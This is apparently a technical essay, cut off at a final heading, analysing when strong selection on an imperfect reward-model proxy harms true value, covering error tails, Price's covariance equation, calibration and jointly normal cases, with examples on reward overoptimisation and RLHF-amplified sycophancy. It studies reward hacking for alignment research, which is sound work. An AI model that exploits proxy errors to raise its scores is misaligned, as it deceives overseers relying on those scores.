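# Proxy errors that are negatively correlated with true value: what strong selection then does to the goal

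## Proxy, true value and error: the model and its results under independence

A proxy is a score that stands in for something harder to measure, and developers of language models depend on proxies at almost every stage of their work. For example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then use its scores to choose which answers the language model should give more often. Suppose raters score answers to factual questions, and a confident tone raises the score whether or not the answer is right. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answers gets more right answers and more confident ones, but can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from correctness and how much from tone.

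Raters do respond to tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write in an assertive or a cautious style and found that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the style was assertive. Human or automated judges also favour longer answers and answers that agree with the user, according to the literature review in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026).

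*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses V for the true value of an output, U for its proxy score, and X = U − V for the error, all in the same unit. If an answer deserves a 5 and the raters give it a 7, its error is +2. These are plain numbers for any one answer, but random variables when answers are drawn at random from a model. "The distribution of X" means how the error varies from draw to draw. The prior mean is the mean of V over these unselected draws, and the true gain from selection is the mean of V after selection minus the prior mean.

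V and X are independent if knowing how good an answer is doesn't help predict its error. In the example, confident phrasing would have to be equally common in right and wrong answers, and raise the score equally in both. Independence is a strong assumption, and most theorems on the subject make it.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. This claim is now called Goodhart's law, and its popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. One of them, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only an inexact measure. Selecting for high U = V + X selects for high X along with high V, so the top scorers are worse than their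 scores suggest.

This much is unavoidable and rather mild. Harder selection may still increase true value, have no further effect on it, or undo some of the gain from milder selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it "weak" Goodhart when further selection is useless to the goal and "strong" Goodhart when it does harm.

### Three models of selection

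The simplest model selects by threshold, keeping every output with U ≥ t and discarding the rest. The question is how the mean of V among the outputs kept, E[V | U ≥ t], changes as t rises.

Best-of-n is closer to practice: draw n outputs for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores matters here, so stretching or squeezing the scale of U changes nothing. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with the response curve Q(u), the mean true value of outputs at rank u, where u runs from 0 at the bottom of the scores to 1 at the top. The mean true value of the winner is then

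∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

an average of the response curve with weights that crowd towards u = 1 as n grows. With n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still fail in the narrow band that best-of-64 actually uses. If the response curve settles at some level as u approaches 1, best-of-n and the threshold both end at that level.

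Training changes the model's probabilities instead of filtering its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers commonly maximise the mean of U minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average, over draws from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the draw's new probability divided by its old one. The optimal solution multiplies each output's old probability by e^(U/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this solution for the equivalent problem with a cap on KL divergence. At β = 1, if one answer scores two points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. A smaller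 β makes this factor larger, so selection is stronger.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by Thomas and Kwa, gives the same caveat about the threshold model, because gradient descent has biases that no filter reproduces.

### Tail weight

How these procedures affect V depends heavily on how often very large errors occur, that is, on P(X > x), the probability of an error above x, and how quickly it falls as x grows.

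From here on, a light tail means one that falls faster than any exponential, as the normal distribution's does. A normally distributed error that has passed four standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of having passed five, and the chance gets smaller with each further standard deviation.

An exponential tail shrinks by the same fraction over every step of equal size. The Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves placed back to back, is the standard example. At scale 1, an error beyond 4 has a 37% chance of being beyond 5, and an error beyond 40 has the same chance of being beyond 41.

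Heavy tails fall more slowly than any exponential, so e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0. Student's t-distribution and power laws have heavy tails. If P(X > x) falls like x⁻³, an error beyond 4 has a 51% chance of being beyond 5, and an error beyond 40 has a 93% chance of being beyond 41. Extreme errors are rare, but a slightly larger error is almost as likely as one that is already extreme.

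A heavy-tailed distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂ from it, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) tends to 2 as x grows. When the sum is very large, it is almost always because one of the draws is very large. Since it could be either one, the probability is about twice that for a single draw. All the heavy-tailed distributions in common use are subexponential, including the lognormal and Pareto.

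Papers use these terms differently. Kwa and colleagues count the exponential tail as light, and Zhang and colleagues use "sub-exponential" in nearly the opposite sense, for tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential. A rating between 1 and 5 has bounded error, so its error cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The definitions still work as approximations when a heavy-tailed curve fits the errors well over the range that selection can reach.

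### Results when error is independent of value

For the threshold model, Kwa and colleagues prove a pair of theorems with opposite conclusions, both for independent V and X.

The paper's Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential, and that the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X, meaning that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p > 1. If P(X > t) falls like t⁻³, for example, P(V > t) has to fall faster than t⁻⁴. Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. In the limit, outputs selected for their very high scores are on average only as good as outputs drawn at random. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the paper's title.

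An example shows why. If the threshold is 100 and the error has the x⁻³ tail, an output of true value 0 needs an error of 100 to pass, while one of true value 2 needs 98 and is about 6% more likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000, that advantage shrinks to 0.6%. As the threshold rises, passing it gives less information about V, so the distribution of true values among the survivors approaches that of all outputs. Outputs could also pass because their true value is exceptionally high, but the condition on the tails makes those too rare to affect the result.

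Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. It requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) to tend to zero, which is slightly stricter than requiring a tail lighter than every exponential. V must have a finite mean and no upper bound, but its tail can otherwise have any shape. Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases. For example, if the error is normal with standard deviation 1 and the threshold is 10, an output with true value 2 is about 80 million times more likely to pass than one with true value 0, because errors of at least 8 are that much more common than errors of at least 10. This advantage grows with the threshold, so stronger selection keeps raising the expected V.

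*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the contrast as one between compromise and specialisation. When value and error are both normal, the most likely way to reach a high total is a moderate amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is disproportionately unlikely. When both are heavy-tailed, the most likely way is for nearly all of the total to come from the one with the heavier tail. If true value has a much heavier tail than error, selecting on the proxy therefore finds outputs with enormous value and quite ordinary errors.

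Exponential reweighting uses the factor e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β) because U = V + X. If the error is independent of true value, e^(X/β) has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels on rescaling. The mean of V is then exactly what it would have been if the developer had reweighted on true value directly. Kwa and colleagues accordingly find that with independent, light-tailed error and unbounded, light-tailed value, mean V goes to infinity as β goes to zero (their Theorem 4).

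The cancellation works only while the average of e^(X/β) is finite. This average is always finite for normal error, finite for Laplace error only while β exceeds the scale of the error, and never finite for heavy-tailed error. In the heavy-tailed case, the penalty no longer limits the mean score. If we raise the combined probability of all outputs scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, the mean score goes up by roughly c or more, while the KL divergence is only about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). This divergence approaches zero as t grows, because log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy. So there are models with an arbitrarily high mean score and almost no KL divergence from the original, and if V is light-tailed, their mean true value is almost unchanged too. Unlike the others, this argument does not need independence. It shows that such models exist, but not whether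 training would find them.

The infinite true value in Theorem 6 doesn't suit factual questions, because an answer can be no better than correct. Gui and colleagues study bounded V, again with independent error, and find three limits for the top of the response curve, depending on the error distribution. With normal error, the curve reaches the maximum possible value. With Laplace error, it levels off strictly between the prior mean and the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the prior mean.

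A case with only two values makes the arithmetic short. Let V be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let half of all answers be right. A score of s then has two explanations: a right answer with error s − 1, or a wrong answer with error s. The share of right answers at that score depends only on how much commoner the smaller error is. With errors of scale 1, Bayes' rule gives these shares:

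| Score U | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

Under Laplace error, once the score s passes 1, an error one unit smaller is always e times as likely, so a higher score adds no information. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same plateau for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponential error. The height of the plateau depends on the scale of the error, and halving the scale raises it from 73% to 88%. Under the t-distribution, the share of right answers peaks at about 76%, near a score of 2.3, then falls back towards its starting value of 50%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this rise and fall as strong Goodhart, but strong selection is harmful here only in comparison with milder selection. With independent error, the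 mean of V after selection never drops below the prior mean, as the next section briefly proves.

These results are all limits, and some are approached only at very large n. Under Student's t error with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain in best-of-n shrinks roughly like n^(−1/ν). At n = 512 that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. In the simulations of Gui and colleagues, the ν = 30 curve was still rising at n = 512, so anyone looking at it would take the error for normal. Kwa and colleagues ran best-of-n on synthetic draws with n up to 65,536. With normal error, true value rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student's t error, true value rose until n was about 100 or 1,000 and then began to fall.

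Given these results, the practical question seems to be whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors, and the evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal on text written by a language model, but were harder to classify on strings of random word fragments. The scores of the smaller one, built on the language model Pythia, were approximately normal on such random strings. Zhang and colleagues also describe commonly used open models as roughly light-tailed. Light tails in U do not prove light tails in X, but they make them likely. If error and true value were also independent, hard selection on such scores should be safe. Yet Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in 2023 that optimizing a reward model's score too far made the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues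 think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, because outputs with high error may have features that people dislike.

In the opening example, a negative correlation between error and true value would mean that wrong answers are the ones that sound most confident. V and X could each have the same distribution as before, including the same tails, with only the pairing of their values changed. What does strong selection yield when the tails stay the same but high error goes with low value?

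## What a negative correlation between error and value does and does not show

When error is negatively correlated with true value, strong selection can do harm, but the correlation alone doesn't determine whether it will. That depends on how an output's chance of selection varies with its true value. With a negative correlation, that chance can rise steeply, stay flat or fall as value increases.

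### True gain as a covariance

All three models of selection give each output a weight w(U) that depends only on its score. An output with weight 2 becomes twice as common relative to an output with weight 1. The mean true value after selection is E[V · w(U)] / E[w(U)], where both averages run over unselected outputs. Subtracting the prior mean E[V] and using a common denominator gives

true gain = (E[V · w(U)] − E[V] · E[w(U)]) / E[w(U)] = Cov(V, w(U)) / E[w(U)],

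because the numerator is the definition of covariance. This is exact whenever the averages are finite. It assumes nothing about independence or tails.

Biologists have known the formula since the 1960s. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) states that mean fitness times the change in a trait's mean equals the covariance of fitness and the trait. It credits Robertson in 1966, Li in 1967 and George Price in 1970 with discovering this independently. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) applies the formula to selection in general, with genetics as one case. Price's full equation has a second term for traits that change between parent and offspring. That term is zero here, because selecting an answer doesn't change how good it is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a training step of a language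 model. The paper's estimates from the equation closely tracked the growth of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

The closest biological counterpart to a threshold is an episode that each animal either survives or doesn't. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, applied the formula to 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian songbird. About 40% of the young died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings survived more often, so the survivors' mean weight was higher. But there was no sign that the genes for weight were also genes for survival, which suggests that something else, such as the timing of the season, affected both. The formula holds whatever the cause, because it uses only the covariance.

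With proxies too, true value can fall even though nothing in the score penalises it. Soubki and colleagues show this in a toy model with 8,192 prompt–answer pairs, where the reward depended on one quality but not on a second trait. Training still made the second trait rarer when it was negatively correlated with the rewarded quality.

### The three forms of selection

Under a threshold, w is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, so E[w(U)] is the overall pass rate P(U ≥ t). Averaging w first among outputs of equal true value gives

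true gain = Cov(V, P(U ≥ t | V)) / P(U ≥ t).

P(U ≥ t | V) is the pass rate at each level of true value. Suppose half of all answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and that 10% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones sound confident enough to pass. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.025. Dividing it by the overall pass rate, 0.15, gives a true gain of about −0.17. Counting answers gives the same result, since a third of the answers that pass are right, compared with half of all answers.

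In best-of-n, an output at rank R, measured from 0 to 1, beats n − 1 random rivals with probability Rⁿ⁻¹. Its weight is n · Rⁿ⁻¹, which averages 1, so

true gain = n · Cov(V, Rⁿ⁻¹).

With two draws this is 2 · Cov(V, R), so best-of-2 helps exactly when true value is positively correlated with rank. More draws shift the weight to the highest ranks.

For exponential reweighting the weight is e^(U/β), and

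true gain = Cov(V, e^(U/β)) / E[e^(U/β)].

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove both of these last formulas for any bounded property of a response. They also derive what happens under weak selection, when β is large. The weight is then close to 1 + U/β, and the true gain is close to

Cov(V, U) / β = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / β.

A slightly negative covariance between value V and error X only makes weak selection less effective. Weak selection becomes harmful only when Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). The effect can still reverse as selection gets stronger, because a few outputs with extreme scores can come to dominate the average.

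Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how well this approximation holds in real training. They edited a reward model so that it gave higher or lower scores for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before any training, they used the covariance between each feature and the change in score to forecast how much of that feature the language model would produce. They set aside two edits under which response length ran out of control. For the other edits, the forecasts agreed across starting models in 20 cases, and in all 20 they predicted the correct direction of change after 200 steps. For headers, list markers and length, the forecasts explained 82% of the change.

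Forecasts of the proxy's error did not last as long. Wang and colleagues measured this error as the gap between the proxy and the average of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance predicted how the edits ranked by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the formatting edits had reversed. The underlying limitation, which Frank describes, is that the equation gives the mean after one step but not the covariance needed for the next. Training changes which outputs the model produces, so a covariance measured on the old outputs goes out of date.

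### Why independent error cannot do worse than random

Suppose the error X is independent of the true value V. An output of true value v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v, which happens with probability P(X ≥ t − v). A better output needs less error to pass, so this probability never falls as v rises.

It follows that the covariance in the threshold formula can't be negative. Let h(V) be the pass rate, and let V′ be a second, independent draw of true value. Then

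Cov(V, h(V)) = ½ · E[(V − V′) · (h(V) − h(V′))].

If V is larger than V′, then h(V) is at least as large as h(V′), and if V is smaller, h(V) is at most as large. The differences V − V′ and h(V) − h(V′) therefore never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative, and neither is its average. This is Chebyshev's association inequality, which Gui and colleagues use for a related result on response curves. The true gain is therefore zero or positive at every threshold, whatever the tails of V and X. The same argument covers best-of-n and exponential reweighting, with the average weight at each level of V replacing the pass rate.

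*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, proves the result by holding the error fixed instead. Among outputs with error x, the threshold removes those with V below t − x. Removing the lowest values from a group can't lower its mean. This holds for every x, so it holds for all the survivors together.

If error and value are independent, then, strong selection can do no worse than leave you where you started. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" because that outcome isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that to model anything worse, they would have needed an assumption about how error and value depend on each other, and they could not think of a simple one.

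The floor applies to the average above a threshold, not to every score above it. Suppose V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the error is 0 or 5 with equal probability, independently of V, so the possible scores are 0, 1, 5 and 6. Every answer scoring 1 is right and every answer scoring 5 is wrong, so the response curve drops between them. If half of all answers are right, a threshold of 1 keeps a group that is two-thirds right, while a threshold of 5 keeps one that is only half right, the same as random choice. Gui and colleagues prove that independent error rules out such drops for every distribution of V only if the error's density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors don't.

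If the error X depends on the value V, an output of value v passes the threshold t with probability P(X ≥ t − v | V = v). Raising v lowers the error needed to pass, but it may also lower the error the output tends to have. Selection can do worse than random only if the second effect is stronger over some range of v, so that better outputs pass less often there. Even then, it does worse only if the losses in that range outweigh the gains elsewhere.

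A proxy can be excellent even when its error has a strong negative correlation with true value. Suppose the error X falls by half a point for every extra point of true value V, apart from independent noise N. Then X = −V/2 + N, and the proxy score is U = V + X = V/2 + N. Better outputs pass more often at every threshold for which the pass rate varies at all. If V has standard deviation 1 and N has standard deviation 0.1, the correlation with value is −0.98 for the error and +0.98 for the score.

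### The sign depends on the units

Doubling every score in that example gives 2U = V + 2N. The ranking of the outputs doesn't change, but the error is now 2N, which is independent of V, so the strong negative correlation came from the choice of units.

In general, if we multiply the scores by a positive constant k, the covariance of the new error with true value is

Cov(V, kU − V) = k · Cov(V, U) − Var(V).

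If a proxy is multiplied by a small enough positive k, its error is negatively correlated with true value, however good the proxy is. But rescaling doesn't change the selection if the threshold or β is rescaled to match. Best-of-n picks the same output, a threshold of kt keeps the outputs that t kept before, and exponential reweighting gives the same result if β is also multiplied by k.

Four equally common answers are enough to see all three signs:

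| Answer | True value V | Score U | Error | Error with scores halved | Error with scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Correlation of error with V | | | 0 | −0.89 | +0.71 |

In every version, D has the highest score and A the lowest, and keeping the top half raises the mean of V from 2 to 3.

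*Price's equation made clear* (2020) warns that not every covariance can be interpreted as selection. Cov(V, w(U)) can, because w is the weight that selection applies, but Cov(V, X) has no such interpretation of its own. Cov(V, X) is negative in every choice of units only if Cov(V, U) is zero or negative, meaning that the score does not rise with true value on average.

Reward models have no natural unit in common with true value, so researchers must choose a scale before subtracting one from the other. Developers usually fit reward models to comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of a score difference reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer to the other. Wang and colleagues standardise both quantities with fixed constants, which is a reasonable convention but affects the sign of the correlation between error and value. If the proxy U and true value V both have standard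 deviation 1 and their correlation is ρ, then Cov(V, U − V) = ρ − 1, which is negative for every imperfect proxy. With ρ = 0.8, the correlation between error and value is −0.32.

Independence is a more substantial claim. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from a score equal to some multiple of V plus independent noise, and notes that rescaling the score to make the multiple 1 changes nothing. A given proxy may have no scale on which its error is independent of V. If it has one, the floor applies on every other scale too, because selection picks the same outputs.

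### A calibrated proxy has negatively correlated errors

Calibration, like the choice of units, can produce a harmless negative correlation. A proxy U is calibrated if the mean true value V of outputs with a given score equals that score, so E[V | U] = U. For example, a grader who reports the probability that an answer is right is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score.

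The errors of a calibrated proxy average zero at each score, so they are uncorrelated with U. Since V = U − X, it follows that

Cov(V, X) = Cov(U, X) − Var(X) = −Var(X).

If the mean true value at each proxy score equals that score, the correlation between error and true value is negative unless the proxy is perfect. The mean true value above any threshold also equals the mean score above it, so it rises with the threshold, and even regressional Goodhart doesn't arise.

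Suppose the grader is calibrated and gives half of all answers a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, so 60% of all answers are right. It underrates every right answer, by 0.2 or 0.6, and overrates every wrong one, by 0.8 or 0.4. The correlation between error and value is −0.91, but keeping only the answers that score 0.8 still raises the share of right answers from 60% to 80%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find a benefit from negative covariance when value and error are jointly normal with mean zero. The mean of V above a high threshold t is then roughly t times

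(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 · Cov(V, X)).

With Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.5, this factor is 0.67 for independent error and 1 for a calibrated proxy, whose covariance is −0.5. The negative covariance therefore gives a better result at the same high threshold t. But it also narrows the spread of scores, so many fewer outputs reach t, and the same threshold selects more strongly.

If we keep the top 1% in both cases, the order reverses, and the true gain is 2.18 with independent error and 1.88 with the calibrated proxy. The negative correlation makes the gain smaller than it would be with independent error of the same size, but the proxy is still very useful. The next section covers how negative the correlation has to be before normal selection does harm.

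### The response curve

Calibration depends on labels too. If a proxy's response curve rises throughout, replacing each score with the mean true value of the outputs that have it keeps the outputs in the same order, so best-of-n picks the same winners. The new proxy is calibrated, so its errors are negatively correlated with true value, even if the original errors were independent of it. If the response curve falls anywhere, this relabelling changes the order, and no order-preserving relabelling can make the proxy calibrated.

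The response curve Q(u) stays the same under every such change of labels. It determines the mean true value for best-of-n and for a threshold that keeps a given share of outputs. For example, keeping the top tenth gives a mean true value equal to the curve's average height between u = 0.9 and u = 1. Selection does worse than random when that average is below the prior mean, and worse than milder selection when it is below the average over a wider band. The result of exponential reweighting also depends on the distances between scores, but if the curve never falls, the true gain can't be negative there either, because Q and the weight rise together.

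The curve also locates the trouble. Gui and colleagues show that going from n draws to n + 1 changes the mean true value by

∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the rise or fall of the curve at rank u. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the hundredth draw depends mainly on the slope near the 99th percentile. They also prove that mean true value, plotted against n, can't have more turning points than the response curve.

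None of this requires an error term. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Thomas and Kwa, acknowledges that the world may be better described as containing pairs (U, V), and that X = U − V may be an unnatural quantity. It still considers the framing relatively natural, and its discussion calls it a choice of notation or definition. The framing is useful for comparing tails, provided that the unit stays fixed. The sign of the correlation does not reliably indicate either harm or safety under selection. Even errors that average zero at every level of true value, and so are uncorrelated with it, can make selection worse than random.

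The response curve, by contrast, can show that error depends on true value whatever unit the scores are in. If some order-preserving relabelling of the scores made the error independent of true value, best-of-n could not do worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt with known correctness. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of scores had at least the average share of correct responses. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a test of code generation. For three of those models, best-of-n was worse than a random pick from the start. Taking the best of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points with InternLM2-7B, by 16 or 17 with Starling-7B and by 8 with Nemotron-340B. So for at least some of these prompts, the models' errors depend on correctness in every unit, in a way that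 favours wrong programs.

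## Normally distributed value and error: how negative the correlation must be to do harm

If true value V and error X are jointly normal, selection does harm only when error falls by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of true value. "Jointly normal" means that every weighted sum of V and X has a normal distribution, including the proxy score U = V + X. This is a stronger assumption than V and X each being normal, because it also restricts how they depend on each other, so that their covariance fully describes the dependence.

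### The gain from selection

Let the true value V have variance a, the error X have variance b, and their covariance be c. Both have mean zero, so the mean of V after selection is the true gain. The covariance of V with the score V + X is a + c, and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c.

To find the mean of V at a given score, split V into a multiple of the score and a remainder: V = kU + W. W is uncorrelated with U if k = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so W averages zero at every score, and

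E[V | U = t] = t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Mean true value plotted against the score is therefore a straight line. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes this line using the elliptical contours of the joint distribution. The line passes through the points where each ellipse reaches its highest and lowest score. When the proxy is positively but imperfectly correlated with value, the line is flatter than the ellipses' long axis, which a reader might mistake for it.

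Breeders measure the strength of selection by its intensity i, the mean score of the selected group in standard deviations above the overall mean. Keeping the top half gives i = 0.80, keeping the top 1% gives 2.67, and best-of-64 gives 2.34. The selected group's mean score is i · √(a + b + 2c), and multiplying by the slope k gives

true gain = i · (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c).

This equals i times the standard deviation of V times the correlation between V and U. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this formula for best-of-n and uses it to compare two judges that score different numbers of candidates. It also shows that i is at most √(2 ln n) in best-of-n, so extra draws soon add little.

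Exponential reweighting by e^(U/β) fits the same formula with i = √(a + b + 2c)/β. The mean of V changes by exactly (a + c)/β, so the previous section's approximation for weak selection is exact at every strength of selection. The KL divergence from the original model is i²/2, so at a divergence of D, a perfect proxy raises the mean of V by √(2D) standard deviations. An imperfect proxy changes it by that amount times the proxy's correlation with V.

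Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that √(2D) is an upper limit for any method of selection when true rewards are independent normal draws. They add a second limit, which grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of pairwise comparisons available for training the proxy. To test this, they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for true value. A straight line in √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward that selection reached with each proxy. They conclude that optimising a reward model is much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is some reason to take the normal model seriously.

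### The threshold for harm

The denominator in the gain formula is positive, so the gain has the same sign as a + c. The condition for harm under weak selection, c below −a, therefore applies at every intensity.

The average error at true value v is (c/a) · v. If c = −a, an answer that is one point better has an error that is one point lower on average, so the two differences cancel in the score. If c < −a, better answers score lower on average.

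The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so c can fall below −a only if b is greater than a, meaning that the error varies more than the value does. In terms of the correlation r between V and X, harm requires r < −√(a/b). A weak negative correlation can therefore be enough, but only if the proxy is very noisy. The correlation must be below −0.71 if the error has twice the variance of the value, below −0.5 if it has four times the variance, and below −0.1 if it has a hundred times.

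Take a = 1 and b = 4, so that the error's standard deviation is twice the value's:

| Correlation of V and X | Covariance of V and U | True gain per unit of i | True gain, best-of-64 | True gain, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Suppose the error's standard deviation is twice that of true value. At a correlation of −0.25, best-of-64 gains slightly less true value than best-of-7 would with independent error of the same size. At −0.5, the score is independent of true value, so selection has no effect on average true value. At −0.75, selection does worse on average than choosing at random, and doubling its intensity doubles the loss.

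In this last case, though, the proxy is bad even before selection, because its correlation with true value among unselected outputs is −0.35. When proxy score and true value are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the higher-scoring of two random outputs has the higher true value with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 38% here. A developer who could measure true value on about 60 random outputs would have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the 5% significance level. The normal model therefore gives no example of a proxy that looks good on unselected outputs but does harm under strong selection.

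### When value varies more than error

If the variances are exchanged, so that a = 4 and b = 1, the correlation has little effect on the gain. The gain per unit of i is 1.79 with independent error, 1.75 at a correlation of −0.25, 1.73 at −0.5 and 1.77 at −0.75. At −1 it is 2, the most that any proxy could achieve.

The gain recovers because a negative correlation has two opposite effects. We can write the error as X = (c/a) · V + N, where N is independent of V and has variance b(1 − r²). The score is then

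U = (1 + c/a) · V + N.

A more negative correlation shrinks the coefficient on V, which makes the score less sensitive to value. But it also shrinks the independent noise N, because more of the error is a fixed multiple of V. At a correlation of −1 no noise is left, so the score is V/2 and ranks every output correctly.

If c is above −a, dividing the score by 1 + c/a turns it into V plus an independent normal error. The proxy therefore ranks outputs exactly as a proxy with that independent error would, and the correlation matters only through its effect on the error's variance. For a = 1 and b = 4, a correlation of −0.25 has the same effect as raising the variance of an independent error from 4 to 15. For a = 4 and b = 1, a correlation of −0.5 raises it only from 1 to 1.33, and a correlation of −0.75 raises it only to 1.12.

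If b is smaller than a, the gain at a given intensity is lowest at c = −b, the covariance of the calibrated proxy from the previous section. The calibrated proxy is therefore the least useful for selection among jointly normal proxies with these two variances, although in this example it still achieves 97% of the gain under independence. When c is below −2ab/(a + b), a correlation of −0.8 in this example, the proxy gives a larger gain than one with independent error of the same variance.

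### Does dependence matter when tails are light?

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude in their 2025 workshop paper that dependence between value and error does not change the nature of Goodhart's law when both are light-tailed. The table for a = 1 and b = 4 seems to contradict this, since a substantial gain becomes a substantial loss as the correlation changes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for jointly normal variables includes the previous section's formula for the mean of V above a high threshold. They also prove that the correlation between V and U within the selected group tends to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier proved this for independent normal errors and called it a very weak form of Goodhart's law; Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "benign".

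The vanishing correlation is harmless in these cases. It shrinks because a high threshold leaves only a narrow range of scores, while the remainder W varies as much as before. For example, the scores in the top 1% have only 31% of the original standard deviation. With a = 1, b = 4 and independent error, the correlation between V and U is 0.45 over all outputs, 0.15 in the top 1% and 0.09 in the top millionth. But stricter selection still raises the mean of V, from 1.19 in the top 1% to 2.21 in the top millionth.

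The correlation can also decline very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for independent error, it stays strong as long as the share of outputs kept exceeds roughly e^(−a/2b), where a is the variance of the value and b is the variance of the error. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the value's, that share is about one output in 270,000.

The correlation between V and U in the selected group also tends to zero when selection does harm, as it does at a correlation of −0.75 between V and X, though here it approaches zero from below. The mean of V is −0.94 in the top 1% and −1.75 in the top millionth, and it falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The correlation in the selected group can therefore tend to zero whether the mean of V rises or falls without limit.

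Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out the losses by assuming that V has a greater variance than X. Then c can't reach −a, whatever the correlation, so the slope is always positive. An appendix to the paper gives the same formulas without the assumption, so they also cover the harmful case.

The assumption is stronger than it looks, because the size of the error depends on the units of the score. If we multiply the scores by a positive constant m, the variance of the new error is

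m² · Var(U) − 2m · Cov(V, U) + Var(V).

If V and U have a positive covariance, a small enough positive m brings the error's variance below Var(V). If their covariance is zero or negative, no positive m does. So, apart from the choice of units, assuming that value varies more than error amounts to assuming that the proxy is positively correlated with value. Among jointly normal proxies, the claim that dependence makes no difference is correct only for those already positively correlated with value.

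### A fixed threshold and a fixed share

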